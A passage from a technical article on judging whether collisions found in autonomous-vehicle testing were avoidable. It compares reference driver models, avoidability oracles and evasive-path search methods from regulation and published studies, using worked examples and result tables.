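3. *Moving to the brake.* It takes another 0.75 seconds before the car begins to slow. Japanese police and courts use the same figure.
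4. *Braking.* Deceleration rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², on a road with a friction coefficient of 1.0.

The model treats the cut-in as dangerous only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. When the car in front brakes instead, the 0.4 seconds start once its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s².

For example, the vehicle under test is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and a car ahead of it in the next lane is travelling at 12 m/s. The car starts to move into the test vehicle's lane at a lateral speed of 1 m/s and keeps its forward speed, so the closing speed is 8 m/s.

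| Stage | Time | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Other car moves 0.375 m sideways | 0.375 s | 3.0 m |
| Driver judges the risk | 0.4 s | 3.2 m |
| Driver moves to the brake | 0.75 s | 6.0 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 4.3 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.75 s | 2.2 m |
| Total | 2.9 s | 18.7 m |

The model driver avoids a collision if the gap is at least 18.7 m when the car starts to move across. About two thirds of that distance is used up before the driver's vehicle begins to slow, so the result depends much more on reaction time than on braking. Braking twice as hard would reduce the required gap by less than 3 m, while reacting half a second sooner would reduce it by 4 m.

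### The fuzzy safety model

The second model in the annex, the fuzzy safety model, describes a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. The name comes from fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

In a cut-in, the model first checks for a risk from the side. It finds one if the other car is ahead, is slower, is moving towards the vehicle's lane and would get there before the vehicle had passed it, with a margin of 0.1 seconds. If any of these conditions fails, the driver does not brake.

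If they all hold, the model calculates two risk scores. The proactive score covers the possibility that the other car brakes hard. For a vehicle at speed u behind a car at speed v, it uses two distances:

d_safe = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 4) − v²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 6) − v²/(2 × 7).

The distances d_safe and d_unsafe both have the form of the RSS following distance, without the assumption that the follower accelerates while reacting. The car ahead brakes at 7 m/s² in both cases, while the vehicle brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² for d_safe and fully at 6 m/s² for d_unsafe. The model subtracts a margin of 2 m from the gap, then sets the score to 0 if the result is above d_safe, to 1 if it is below d_unsafe, and to a proportionate value if it is in between.

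The critical score is similar, but it assumes the other car holds its speed, so it rises above zero only when a collision is already close. If it is above zero, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the score. Otherwise, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² times the proactive score. Either way, braking begins after 0.75 seconds and builds at 12.65 m/s³.

In the worked cut-in, d_unsafe is 38 m, so the proactive score is 1 for any gap under 40 m. Suppose the gap is 18 m when the other car starts to cut in. The fuzzy model's driver reacts to the first sideways movement and begins to brake after 0.75 seconds. Even braking at 4 m/s², this driver matches the other car's speed after the gap has shrunk by 15.2 m, which leaves almost 3 m. The Japanese model's driver brakes nearly twice as hard but starts about 0.8 seconds later, and hits the other car at a relative speed of about 3 m/s. The collision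 is therefore preventable under only one of the regulation's two models.

The binding cut-in condition gives another limit. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the car measures 1.8 m across its tyres, its tyre is 0.3 m over the marking after 1.15 seconds. The gap must then exceed 8.1 m for the condition to apply, so the gap at the start must exceed 17.3 m. At 18 m, the regulation therefore requires the system to avoid a collision that the Japanese driver could not avoid. At a slower sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, the Japanese driver needs a starting gap of only 21.7 m to avoid a collision, but the binding condition does not apply unless that gap exceeds 26.5 m. The regulation starts timing at the lane marking, so it neither counts the early warning that a slow drift gives nor requires the system to act on it.

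### U-turns and swerves

The annex covers only vehicles travelling in the same direction. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, extend the Japanese model to oncoming traffic. They consider a car that makes a U-turn in front of the vehicle under test and a car that swerves out of its lane to avoid an obstacle.

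Their avoidability oracle takes a test case and replaces the autopilot with the careful driver. If the driver avoids a collision, the oracle classifies the test case as collision-avoidable, and otherwise as collision-unavoidable. (The sentence that explains this definition in the paper swaps the two terms, but the rest of the paper follows the definition.)

In the U-turn, the oncoming car travels at 10 or 15 km/h and turns with its steering wheel at full lock. With 2.5 m between its axles and its front wheels at 30 degrees, it follows a circle of radius 2.5/sin 30° = 5 m, so a half-turn at 10 km/h takes about 5.7 seconds. The reference driver perceives the risk when a corner of the car first crosses into any lane on the reference driver's side of the road, and begins to brake 1.15 seconds later. In a swerve, the reference driver perceives the risk when the car enters the reference driver's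 own lane.

Tran and colleagues then vary the speeds and the distance at which the U-turn begins. In one example, the vehicle under test is travelling at 20 km/h in the second lane from the centre of the road, and the other car is travelling at 10 km/h. The driver collides if the U-turn begins 15 m away but not if it begins 16 m away. The driver needs 10 m to stop after perceiving the risk, and the vehicle covers the rest of the distance before the other car has crossed the centre line.

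For their experiments, they chose test cases just on the avoidable side of this boundary, where a competent driver would avoid a collision by only a small margin. They ran each case three times. They tested a February 2025 version of Autoware and six end-to-end agents. They also tested Autoware with a safety shield, which brakes whenever the estimated time to collision with a detected object falls below 2 seconds. Of the 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision.

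No system collided in a U-turn when it was driving in the lane nearest the centre. The table shows the number of collisions in the other two situations at 14 km/h, the only speed at which Tran and colleagues tested all six agents.

| System | U-turn, second lane (6 runs) | Swerve (18 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 0 | 5 |
| Autoware with shield | not tested | 0 |
| InterFuser | 6 | 17 |
| LAV | 6 | 0 |
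| TransFuser | 1 | 18 |
| Latent TransFuser | 6 | 18 |
| Late Fusion | 6 | 18 |
| Geometric Fusion | 6 | 18 |

At 20 to 40 km/h, Autoware collided in 39 of 54 swerves without the shield and 3 of 54 with it. In U-turns from the second lane, it collided in 9 of 30 runs without the shield and none with it.

These results support the benchmark without relying on the driver model. Every test case had at least one run without a collision, which shows that a safe policy exists for that case. At 14 km/h this holds within each of the two simulators, so the agents' failures cannot be explained by Autoware having an easier simulation. For example, LAV completed every swerve test that TransFuser failed without a collision.

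The shield also helps locate Autoware's fault. In one U-turn collision, 1.7 seconds before impact, Autoware was still predicting that the other car would cut diagonally across the lanes and leave the road. It corrected the prediction only 0.7 seconds before impact, too late for even the careful driver to begin braking. Tran and colleagues suspect inaccurate perception, which in Autoware includes predicting where other cars will go. But the shield prevented nearly all the collisions using the same detected objects, so Autoware had enough information to brake and failed to act on it in time.

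The oracle does not take into account how narrowly a collision was avoided. At 30 km/h, Autoware avoided all nine collisions with cars that swerved at 10 km/h, but the shortest time to collision in each run was between 0.01 and 0.17 seconds, which a passenger would hardly consider safe.

Some of these tests fall outside Li and colleagues' nominal conditions, in which other road users obey the law. A driver who makes a U-turn has to give way to oncoming traffic, so under rights-based responsibility the collision would be that driver's fault. The careful-driver standard covers how well a driver copes with such mistakes by others. Tran and colleagues simplify the other driver's behaviour by keeping the car at a constant speed, whereas a real driver might stop halfway through the turn on seeing the vehicle under test. That could make the collision easier or harder to avoid, depending on where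 the car stopped.

### One set of collisions, three reference drivers

Applying several reference driver models to the same collisions shows most clearly how much the choice of model matters. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes CARS, a generator that trains one surrounding car at a time to get in the way of the vehicle under test. After a collision, the tester replays it with the other car's path unchanged. A reference driver controls the speed of the vehicle under test, which stays on its recorded route. If the replay contains no collision, the original collision counts against the autopilot.

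In city traffic from the nuScenes dataset, CARS produced 408 collisions.

| Standard | Share avoidable |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model | 88.7% |
| Japanese careful driver | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of the three | 2.2% |

For the remaining 24% (about 98 collisions), the result depends on which reference driver the tester chose. A developer who wanted a low failure count would prefer the Japanese driver, which classes 20.3% of the collisions as unavoidable, while RSS classes only 2.9% that way. Xiao and colleagues use the fuzzy model as their main standard and describe it as prescribed by Regulation No. 157, although it appears in the annex as guidance. They report all three results, which is better than relying on any one of them.

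The fuzzy model also grades collisions by how difficult they were to avoid. Of the 362 that its driver avoided, 129 were easy, 207 medium and 26 hard, with "hard" meaning close to full emergency braking. A collision that was easy to avoid is stronger evidence against an autopilot than a hard one, because a small error in the model's reaction time or braking is less likely to change whether its driver avoids the collision.

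Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7% is a lower bound on the true share of avoidable collisions. If the model driver avoids a collision by braking, then some braking policy avoids it, and so some policy avoids it:

avoidable by the fuzzy driver ⇒ avoidable by braking ⇒ avoidable.

Neither implication holds in reverse, since another driver might brake sooner or steer. The logic is sound if the vehicle can perform the braking in the replay, but the published formula does not ensure this. It subtracts the model driver's braking from the original car's recorded speed. If the original car was already slowing at 3 m/s² and the model driver brakes at 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 9 m/s², which exceeds the model's limit and possibly the tyres'. Some collisions in which the autopilot braked too gently may therefore look more avoidable than they were.

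In recordings from a German roundabout, the share of collisions avoided falls to 57.5% for the fuzzy model, 52.0% for the Japanese driver and 70.7% for RSS. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to curved approaches and conflicts from the side, where a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a collision. Slowing down may leave the vehicle in the other car's path, where a small turn of the wheel would have cleared it. The fuzzy model's driver also does not brake for a car that is alongside or travelling faster, as a car already in a roundabout may be. Confined to the recorded route, this driver would have had the other 42.5% of the roundabout collisions, but that does not show they were unavoidable. On Chinese motorways, the fuzzy model avoided 76.4% of collisions.

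### How often must the driver succeed?

A fixed reaction time produces a sharp boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions, but real drivers' reaction times vary, so De Gelder and Op den Camp give their model driver a random reaction time with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds. The driver brakes at up to 6 m/s² and ignores vehicles more than 150 m away. De Gelder and Op den Camp run each test case between 7 and 100 times, until they are confident whether the driver collides in more than half of the runs. If it does, they class the collision as not reasonably preventable. At 10 m/s, their driver could prevent a collision in every cut-in with a gap of more than 20 m.

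The chosen 50% threshold means that a collision still counts as preventable if 40% of skilled, attentive drivers would also have crashed. A tester who wanted to blame the autopilot only for collisions that almost any good driver would have avoided would need a much lower threshold.

They also put a number on "reasonably foreseeable". For this, they used 63 hours of recordings of 20 experienced drivers on a prescribed route.

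The recordings contain 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. A probability distribution was fitted to their gaps and speeds to find a range such that a vehicle would meet a cut-in outside it only once in a set number of hours. If once in 10 hours is acceptable, the range must contain 1 − 0.1/4.7 = 97.9% of cut-ins. One such range includes cut-ins in which the other car travels at 70% of the vehicle's speed or more. If the limit is once in 100 hours, the range extends down to 10%. The cut-in in the worked example, at 60%, is therefore foreseeable only under the second threshold.

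The limits also depend on the statistical method. A second method, designed for extreme values, gives limits of 81% and 42% instead of 70% and 10%. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that large fleets would need a far stricter threshold than once in 100 hours. They also acknowledge that the hours of data must roughly match the interval, so a threshold of once in a million hours would need about a million hours of recordings.

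In their simulations, the model driver also collides in about 0.21% of cut-ins and 0.08% of encounters with a braking car ahead. At the recorded rates of 4.7 and 20.6 encounters an hour, that makes one collision in about 40 hours of driving. No skilled and attentive person crashes that often. Either the fitted distributions contain too many extreme cases or the model driver is much worse than a real one, perhaps because it does not anticipate or steer. Either way, the benchmark as it stands would be far too easy to beat. De Gelder and Op den Camp call for evidence that the simulations are realistic before anyone uses the method to assess real risks.

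A tester can apply the standard to each test case or to a whole category, such as all cut-ins. An autopilot passes the category standard if it collides less often across the category than the model driver, even if it fails in some cases that a person would handle easily. The case-by-case standard doesn't allow such failures, but de Gelder and Op den Camp point out that it could delay vehicles that would already make the roads safer.

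In its collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares its vehicles with a reference model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". NIEON represents a driver who is neither drunk nor distracted and is looking at the danger when it develops. Many drivers in real crashes fall short of that, so matching NIEON is harder than matching the average driver. The test cases also include situations that Waymo's vehicles had not met on the road but that its engineers consider foreseeable.

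### A human standard or a machine's limits

If the car in the worked example cuts in only 15 m ahead, the Japanese reference driver has 2.8 m left when braking begins and hits the car at a relative speed of about 7 m/s, so the collision counts as unpreventable. But an automated vehicle doesn't need time to move a foot to the brake pedal, so it might be able to avoid the collision. The table compares the starting gap that each standard requires.

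| Standard | Smallest starting gap |
|---|---|
| Japanese careful driver | 18.7 m |
| Regulation's cut-in condition | 17.3 m |
| Fuzzy safety model | at most 15.3 m |
| Autopilot that notices after 0.375 m and brakes 0.2 s later | 11.1 m |
| Same brakes, applied at the first sideways movement | 6.5 m |

The 0.2 seconds is an assumption, and the last two rows use the Japanese driver's braking. An autopilot that quick could avoid a collision at 15 m with almost 4 m to spare. If it failed to, a tester who used the Japanese driver as the standard would excuse the failure because that driver could not have avoided the collision either. The annex to Regulation No. 157 states that automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards. The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and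 this requirement does not mention a human driver.

The machine's limits are not a fair standard on their own either. To avoid a collision at 6.5 m, the autopilot would have to brake as soon as the other car moved sideways, before it could tell a cut-in from ordinary wandering. An autopilot that braked at every such movement would endanger the traffic behind it.

A human standard can also be too strict for the vehicle. The Japanese reference driver brakes at 7.6 m/s² on a road with perfect grip, but no car could exceed 4.9 m/s² on the wet road in the earlier example. With the higher figure, the reference driver would avoid collisions there that no real car could avoid. The tester should therefore limit the reference driver's braking to what the vehicle's brakes and tyres can deliver on that road. Limiting it to the autopilot's own settings would again let developers set their own standard.

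With that correction, the human standard works best as a minimum. An autopilot has failed if it has a collision that a competent driver would have avoided, whatever its sensors and computers could do. A collision at 8 m would be poor evidence against any autopilot, because even the quick one in the table could not have avoided it. Between 11.1 and 18.7 m, blame depends on what society expects of automated vehicles. These collisions are excusable if the vehicles only need to be no worse than a careful person. If they are meant to prevent crashes that people cannot, the tester needs a reference driver with a machine's reaction time, and regulators would have to shorten that time as the technology improves.

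## Searching for a manoeuvre that would have avoided the collision

The reference drivers in the UN annex can only brake, so they would hit some obstacles that a vehicle could avoid by steering slightly. A tester can remove this limitation by searching for any path, with steering allowed, that would have taken the vehicle under test safely through the same test case. If the model of the vehicle is right, one such path proves that the collision was avoidable. Search methods differ in which paths they cover, so a failed search is stronger evidence of an unavoidable collision with some methods than with others.

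### States from which a collision is inevitable

The theory comes from robotics. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. The obstacles may be fixed or moving. If q is the state of the vehicle and s the movements of everyone else, then

*q is an inevitable collision state if and only if (p, s) contains a collision for every policy p that starts from q and stays within the vehicle's limits.*

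A vehicle is in an inevitable collision state if no manoeuvre can avoid a collision. A test case that starts in such a state is infeasible, and, traffic rules aside, any other test case is feasible. If the vehicle starts outside such a state and the autopilot drives it into one, the collision was avoidable until that moment.

In the fixed-obstacle example, the car with the stronger brakes enters an inevitable collision state if it is still travelling at 20 m/s when it comes within 25 m of the obstacle. A tester who can find this moment does not have to choose an arbitrary window, such as the last two seconds before impact.

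*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on motion planning, describes how the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable grows with speed. At very low speed, this region is hardly larger than the obstacle. For a robot moving along a straight line, it grows with the square of the speed, as the braking distance does. On a surface, the robot can also swerve round a small obstacle, and the shape of the region becomes much more complicated.

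### When steering works and braking is too late

Suppose a car's tyres can accelerate it at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, and it has to move 2 m sideways to clear a fixed obstacle. At a sideways acceleration of a, the car moves w metres to the side in √(2w/a) seconds, or 0.71 seconds here. It is then moving sideways at 5.7 m/s and needs another 2 m to straighten up, so the whole manoeuvre needs 4 m of room. If only 2 m is free, the car has to steer back halfway through, and the manoeuvre takes 2√(w/a), or 1 second. The table shows how far ahead the obstacle must be.

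| Speed | Braking to a stop | Steering with 2 m of room | Steering with 4 m of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 10 m | 7.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 20 m | 14.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 30 m | 21.2 m |

The steering distance rises in proportion to the speed, while the braking distance rises with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s, the car should brake. At 20 m/s, it would need 25 m to stop, but it can still steer round an obstacle 18 m away with 4 m of room. A feasibility check based only on braking and acceleration would find no safe policy here. The example slightly understates the steering distance, because a real car needs time to build up sideways force.

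Braking and steering draw on the same tyre grip. A car that uses all 8 m/s² for steering has none left for braking, and the two accelerations must satisfy

a_brake² + a_steer² ≤ 8².

The best mixture at 20 m/s is mostly steering with a little braking, which reduces the 14.1 m to just under 13.9 m. If the obstacle is any closer, the car is in an inevitable collision state. A search that limits braking and steering to 8 m/s² each, without limiting their combination, allows a total acceleration of up to 11.3 m/s². It would find a path round an obstacle only 12.2 m away and so class an unavoidable collision as avoidable.

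Other obstacles make the calculation harder because the tester cannot treat them one at a time. A car at 20 m/s can avoid a broken-down car 18 m ahead by steering into the free lane on its left. A second broken-down car in that lane, also 18 m ahead, would be harmless by itself because the approaching car could stay in its own lane. If the road has only those two lanes, the two broken-down cars together make a collision inevitable. Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011), in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, explain that each new object therefore requires a new calculation, and that the computation this takes has limited the use of the concept. They modify the calculation so that a computer can add obstacles in sequence.

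### The area the car can still reach

A computer can keep track of every state the car could be in, instead of testing paths one by one. It starts from the present state and works out every state the car could reach in the next fraction of a second. It removes the states in which the car would overlap another road user, and repeats the process from those that remain. The positions left at a given time form the drivable area. If this area becomes empty, every path has ended in a collision.

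Earlier methods tried only a sample of control inputs and could miss one that would have avoided the collision. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) therefore use reachable sets in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*. Their example algorithm handles only static surroundings.

The exact set is usually too complicated in shape to store, so the computer replaces it with simpler shapes, such as boxes. If the boxes cover at least everything the car can reach, an empty set proves that the collision was unavoidable, but a non-empty set is inconclusive because it may contain only positions the car could never reach. If the boxes cover only positions the car can certainly reach, any remaining position proves that the collision was avoidable, but an empty set is inconclusive.

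Separate limits for braking and steering form a box that covers too much, because it includes combinations that real tyres cannot deliver. A tester using these limits could wrongly conclude that a car can avoid an obstacle 13 m away. The limits are still useful at 10 m, because if a car that could use the whole box cannot avoid the obstacle, a real car cannot either.

The states outside the region of inevitable collision form the largest feasible region. FREA, a test generator from 2024, estimates this region from recorded data, then trains surrounding vehicles to create danger while ensuring that the vehicle under test can still avoid a collision. The estimated region can be too large or too small, especially where it depends on emergency manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings.

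### Asking a solver for an evasive path

With recorded traffic, the tester knows what every other vehicle went on to do. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) uses this knowledge to find the moment at which a collision became unavoidable. The inputs are the state of the vehicle under test at a chosen moment and the later movements of the vehicles around it. A solver searches for a sequence of actions, one for each time step, that follows the dynamics of the vehicle under test and keeps it clear of the others. Any such sequence will do, even if it is slow or uncomfortable. The tester can repeat the search from later and later starting points to find the first moment from which the solver fails.

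To simplify the geometry, the method represents each vehicle by three circles, at its rear, centre and front. Three equal circles that fully cover a car 4.8 m long and 1.8 m wide have a radius of 1.2 m and stick out 0.3 m beyond each side of the car. The solver would therefore reject any path on which two such cars pass with less than 0.6 m between them, although a real car might fit through.

Many solvers also improve a first guess step by step, which can fail when there is more than one way round an obstacle. A solver that starts with a path to the left may keep adjusting it and never find the free path on the right. Both faults make a collision look unavoidable when a safe manoeuvre existed.

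The opposite error can arise when the recording ends too soon, because the method then assumes that the other vehicles keep their last speed and heading. If one of them was about to brake, the solver may find a path through a space that would not have been free.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A2CoST*, try to ensure that the vehicle under test can avoid a collision before they search for one. They describe a motorway to a logic solver, which plans a collision-free course for all the vehicles, including a stand-in for the vehicle under test. Requiring the stand-in to finish ahead of the others, for example, prevents them from boxing it in. The autopilot then replaces the stand-in, and an optimiser adjusts the other vehicles' manoeuvres until there is a collision. Finally, the program brings back the stand-in and, with the other vehicles' movements fixed, randomly varies the details of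 the stand-in's planned manoeuvres until it avoids the collision.

Wang and Xu's team expect the last step to be straightforward because the original plan was free of collisions. But the optimiser has since changed the other vehicles' movements, so that plan no longer guarantees that a collision can be avoided. The program also tries only variations on one sequence of manoeuvres. If the stand-in's plan was to change lanes and accelerate, the program won't test whether braking would have worked. As published, the final loop runs until it succeeds, so a tester who stops it after an hour still doesn't know whether the collision was avoidable.

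Counting the safe paths is more informative than checking only whether one exists. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues generate a set of possible paths and identify the safe ones from different starting times. A test case with hundreds of paths that remain safe until just before impact is much easier than one with a single path that stops being safe early.

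### Changing the settings of the same autopilot

All these searches need a model of how the vehicle moves. Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, use the autopilot itself instead of building one. They call a collision avoidable if the autopilot, with different settings, would have avoided it in the same test case.

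The settings belong to the path planner, the part of the autopilot that decides where to drive. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (2019) describes a planner that lists possible short paths and gives each a penalty, which is a weighted sum of several undesirable features. Suppose gentle braking scores 1 for discomfort and 4 for danger, and a swerve scores 6 and 1. With equal weights, the totals are 5 and 7, so the planner brakes gently. If the weight on danger doubles, the totals are 9 and 8, so the planner swerves.

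Calò and colleagues compare two ways of searching. The sequential search first looks for a collision and then for weights that avoid it. The combined search looks for both at once. It found more avoidable collisions, and in some cases it found them where the sequential search found none. A search for collisions alone can end at crashes so severe that no choice of weights prevents them.

The definition requires no expert judgement, and the new weights show the developer what to change. But Tran and colleagues object that it assumes the autopilot's only fault is its configuration. If the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, the planner plans for an empty road, and changing its weights may make no difference. The definition would then class the collision as unavoidable even if the car had 50 m to stop. They add that the definition depends on the design of one planner, so it cannot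 serve as a common standard for different autopilots.

An experiment in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how much re-tuning can miss. They ran a simple rule-based planner in recorded scenes from nuScenes. It collided in 4.6% of scenes when it used the same settings for all of them, and in 3.2% when it used the best settings for each scene. The real car had driven through every scene without a collision, so its recorded path was safe even in the 3.2% where re-tuning would class the collision as unavoidable. The planner could not change lanes, for example, under any settings.

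### Putting another driver at the wheel

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewind the simulation to two seconds before a collision, to allow for reaction time. If they rewound further, the car could avoid the collision merely by reaching the junction later, without responding any better. They then try up to 100 combinations of the planner's three settings. If none prevents the collision, they switch to a different control program.

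This substitute uses a neural network that estimates the probability of a crash if the car takes a given action now and drives at random afterwards. At each step, the substitute compares 30 random combinations of acceleration and steering and picks the one with the lowest estimate.

Nishiyama and colleagues tested a planner at a junction, with either an oncoming car turning across its path or a car crossing from the side. They used two groups of simulated drivers, one with similar habits and one with varied habits, and ran 15,000 simulations for each combination.

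| Situation and other drivers | Collisions | Avoided by re-tuning | Avoided only by the substitute | Avoided by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns, similar drivers | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns, varied drivers | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses, similar drivers | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses, varied drivers | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Re-tuning failed to prevent 270 of the 511 collisions, and the substitute driver prevented 136 of those 270. A tester who relied on re-tuning alone would have wrongly classified at least half of the 270 as unavoidable. The vehicle under test had a top speed of only 2 m/s, so the proportions may be quite different at normal road speeds.

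The simulation also lets the other vehicles react after the rewind, whereas the replays in CARS keep the other car's path fixed. Reacting traffic is more realistic, but a collision may then count as avoidable because the other driver gave way. It may also wrongly count as unavoidable, since another vehicle might respond to a sensible manoeuvre by moving into the way.

Some of the 134 remaining collisions look unavoidable. In one group, the other car left its course and drove straight at the vehicle under test. The only evidence that the rest were unavoidable is that one imperfect driver also crashed. Its estimates were approximate, and the action that would have worked may not have been among its 30 random choices.

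### Discarding the crashes that a search cannot solve

Developers who use generated crashes to improve an autopilot can do without some good ones, so they often discard any crash for which they cannot find a way to avoid the collision. Rempe and colleagues do this in STRIVE, which generates crashes using a neural network trained to model how traffic moves. The network represents each vehicle's future path as a list of numbers. STRIVE creates a crash by adjusting the numbers for the surrounding vehicles. It then searches for a solution by keeping those vehicles close to their crash paths and adjusting the numbers for the vehicle under test until that vehicle avoids the others.

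Rempe and colleagues found a solution for 86.8% of the crashes involving the rule-based planner and 82.4% of those involving a planner that repeated the recorded drive. Crashes in which another vehicle hit the vehicle under test from behind were the most likely to have no solution.

The unsolved crashes may have been avoidable. The solver favours paths that resemble the network's training data, which contain no collisions, so it is unlikely to try an extreme swerve. It can also produce solutions that a real car could not follow. STRIVE keeps paths plausible with a simplified car model that does not calculate tyre grip, so a solution that works on a dry road might be impossible on a wet one.

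The learned traffic model also affects comparisons between generators. For crashes that both STRIVE and a simpler generator produced, the solution rate was 83.5% for STRIVE and 73.4% for the simpler generator. The simpler generator's crashes may have been harder to avoid, but its traffic also looked less like the training data, which may have made the solver less effective.

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFusion, a method for training planners on crashes. It tests each generated crash scene against a fixed list of paths. To build the list, the researchers took 700,000 four-second paths from nuPlan, a database of real driving, grouped similar ones and kept the centre of each group. A simulator adapts each path to the car's current motion and simulates the car following it through the scene. If every path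 leads to a collision, the researchers discard the scene. After a manual review, 1,902 scenes remained.

The check covers steering as well as braking, and it is easy to repeat because the list of paths never changes. Its weakness is that ordinary driving contains few emergency manoeuvres. The centre of a group is a kind of average, so the list may lack a hard swerve even if the data contain one. If a car could avoid an obstacle only at the limit of its grip, every path on the list would then hit the obstacle, and the check would discard an avoidable collision.

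The four-second limit can cause the opposite error. Suppose a car escapes a cut-in by moving into the oncoming lane, where it meets a lorry five seconds later. The path passes the check, although the car may already be in an inevitable collision state when the check ends. A path is better evidence that a safe manoeuvre existed if it ends with the car stationary where nobody will hit it, or following traffic at a safe distance.

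The fixed list is a reasonable compromise for training. SafeFusion's planner chooses from the same list, so if no listed path avoids the collision, the planner has no correct answer to learn. But the list would be an arbitrary standard for judging an autopilot that doesn't choose from it.

### Rules that need no search

Several testers use a quick rule instead of a search. For example, the two-second check by Ghazal and colleagues tests whether there is 5 m of free space to one side or enough room to stop with 1.5 m to spare.

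The rule can classify an avoidable collision as unavoidable. Consider a car travelling at 30 m/s that is 60 m from a fixed obstacle when the two seconds begin. It is too close to stop, but one lane beside it is free. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the lanes are 3.5 m wide, it has about 4.4 m of free space. This is less than 5 m, so the rule classifies the collision as unavoidable, even though the car in the steering example needed only 30 m to move over and straighten up.

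The rule can also count an unavoidable collision as avoidable. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light with 2 m clear in front of it when another car hits it from behind. The waiting car's stopping distance is zero, so the 2 m of clear road satisfies the rule and the collision counts as avoidable. This could happen in their tests because their generator can place other cars behind the vehicle under test.

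Ghazal and colleagues call the result weak evidence of a correctable fault and say it cannot replace reachability analysis. With the Carla simulator's built-in autopilot, they classed 39.8% of collisions as avoidable in one set-up and 80.3% in another. The set-ups differed in how they controlled the speed of the vehicle under test, and the stopping distance in the rule depends on the square of that speed.

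Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*, ask whether the autopilot had time to notice the danger. They count a collision as avoidable if the other vehicle was within range of both the camera and the lidar in at least 90% of the last 60 frames (2.7 of the last 3 seconds). The path searches have no such check against hindsight.

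Babikian and colleagues chose the period for a car driving at 3 m/s, but it is longer than a car needs at that speed. If the other vehicle comes into range only 2 seconds before impact, the rule classes the collision as unavoidable, and they would exclude the run from their analysis. Yet the car travels 6 m in those 2 seconds, and Transfuser, the autopilot they tested, can stop in 1.9 m even from 4 m/s.

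At higher speeds, the same period would be too short. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 81 m in 2.7 seconds, while Apollo needs 99 m to stop. Under the rule, the autopilot would be at fault for hitting a stationary vehicle it could not have stopped for. The definition of detection is also loose. It requires only that part of the other vehicle be inside the sensor's field of view, so a car hidden behind a house could count as detected.

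The extent of the contact is another rough guide to whether a collision was avoidable. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) directs its search towards collisions with a small area of impact, on the grounds that a smaller change in steering would have prevented them. This helps to find cases close to the boundary between a crash and a near miss, but it would be an unreliable way to decide whether a particular collision could have been avoided. A car that clips another vehicle while driving beside a concrete wall may have had no room to steer away, and a car that runs squarely into a parked lorry may have had 100 m in which to brake.

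### Why a failed search proves so little

If the search finds a path that avoids the collision, anyone can check it by driving that path in the simulator, with the vehicle's real limits and the other road users' movements unchanged. A search that finds no such path shows that the collision was unavoidable only if it covered every path the vehicle could have taken.

Checking every path is rarely practical. Suppose the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate while steering left, straight or right, which gives nine choices at each step. With a new choice every half second, there are 9⁶, or about 530,000, possible paths over 3 seconds, and a computer can try them all. With a choice every tenth of a second, there are 9³⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, and the search would still leave out all intermediate degrees of braking and steering. LaValle wrote in a textbook that there was no practical way to determine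 accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision.

A program that could always find a safe manoeuvre would do much of an autopilot's work. Its task is easier when the traffic is recorded, because the recording gives everyone's exact positions and future movements, and the program can take hours over each decision. When the other road users react, their future movements are no longer fixed, and the program loses its most valuable advantage. It then has to predict their responses to each manoeuvre, as an autopilot does, and a wrong prediction can lead it to reject a safe path or accept a dangerous one. Nishiyama and colleagues' substitute driver is in effect a second autopilot and has its own faults.

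Testers can still prove some collisions unavoidable by modelling the vehicle as more capable than it is. If a car with impossibly strong brakes and unlimited grip for braking and steering could not escape, the real car could not either. Testers can run this calculation first, then search for a path that respects the real car's limits. Collisions that neither step settles belong in a separate category, "no solution found". If testers counted these as unavoidable, a weaker search program would make the autopilot look better because it would miss more escape paths.

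## Test results with and without the feasibility check

Many testers report collision counts without checking whether the vehicle under test could have avoided the collisions. Other researchers later examined some of these collisions to determine who caused them. Li and colleagues instead checked whether a safe policy existed before running thousands of tests.

### Who caused the accidents

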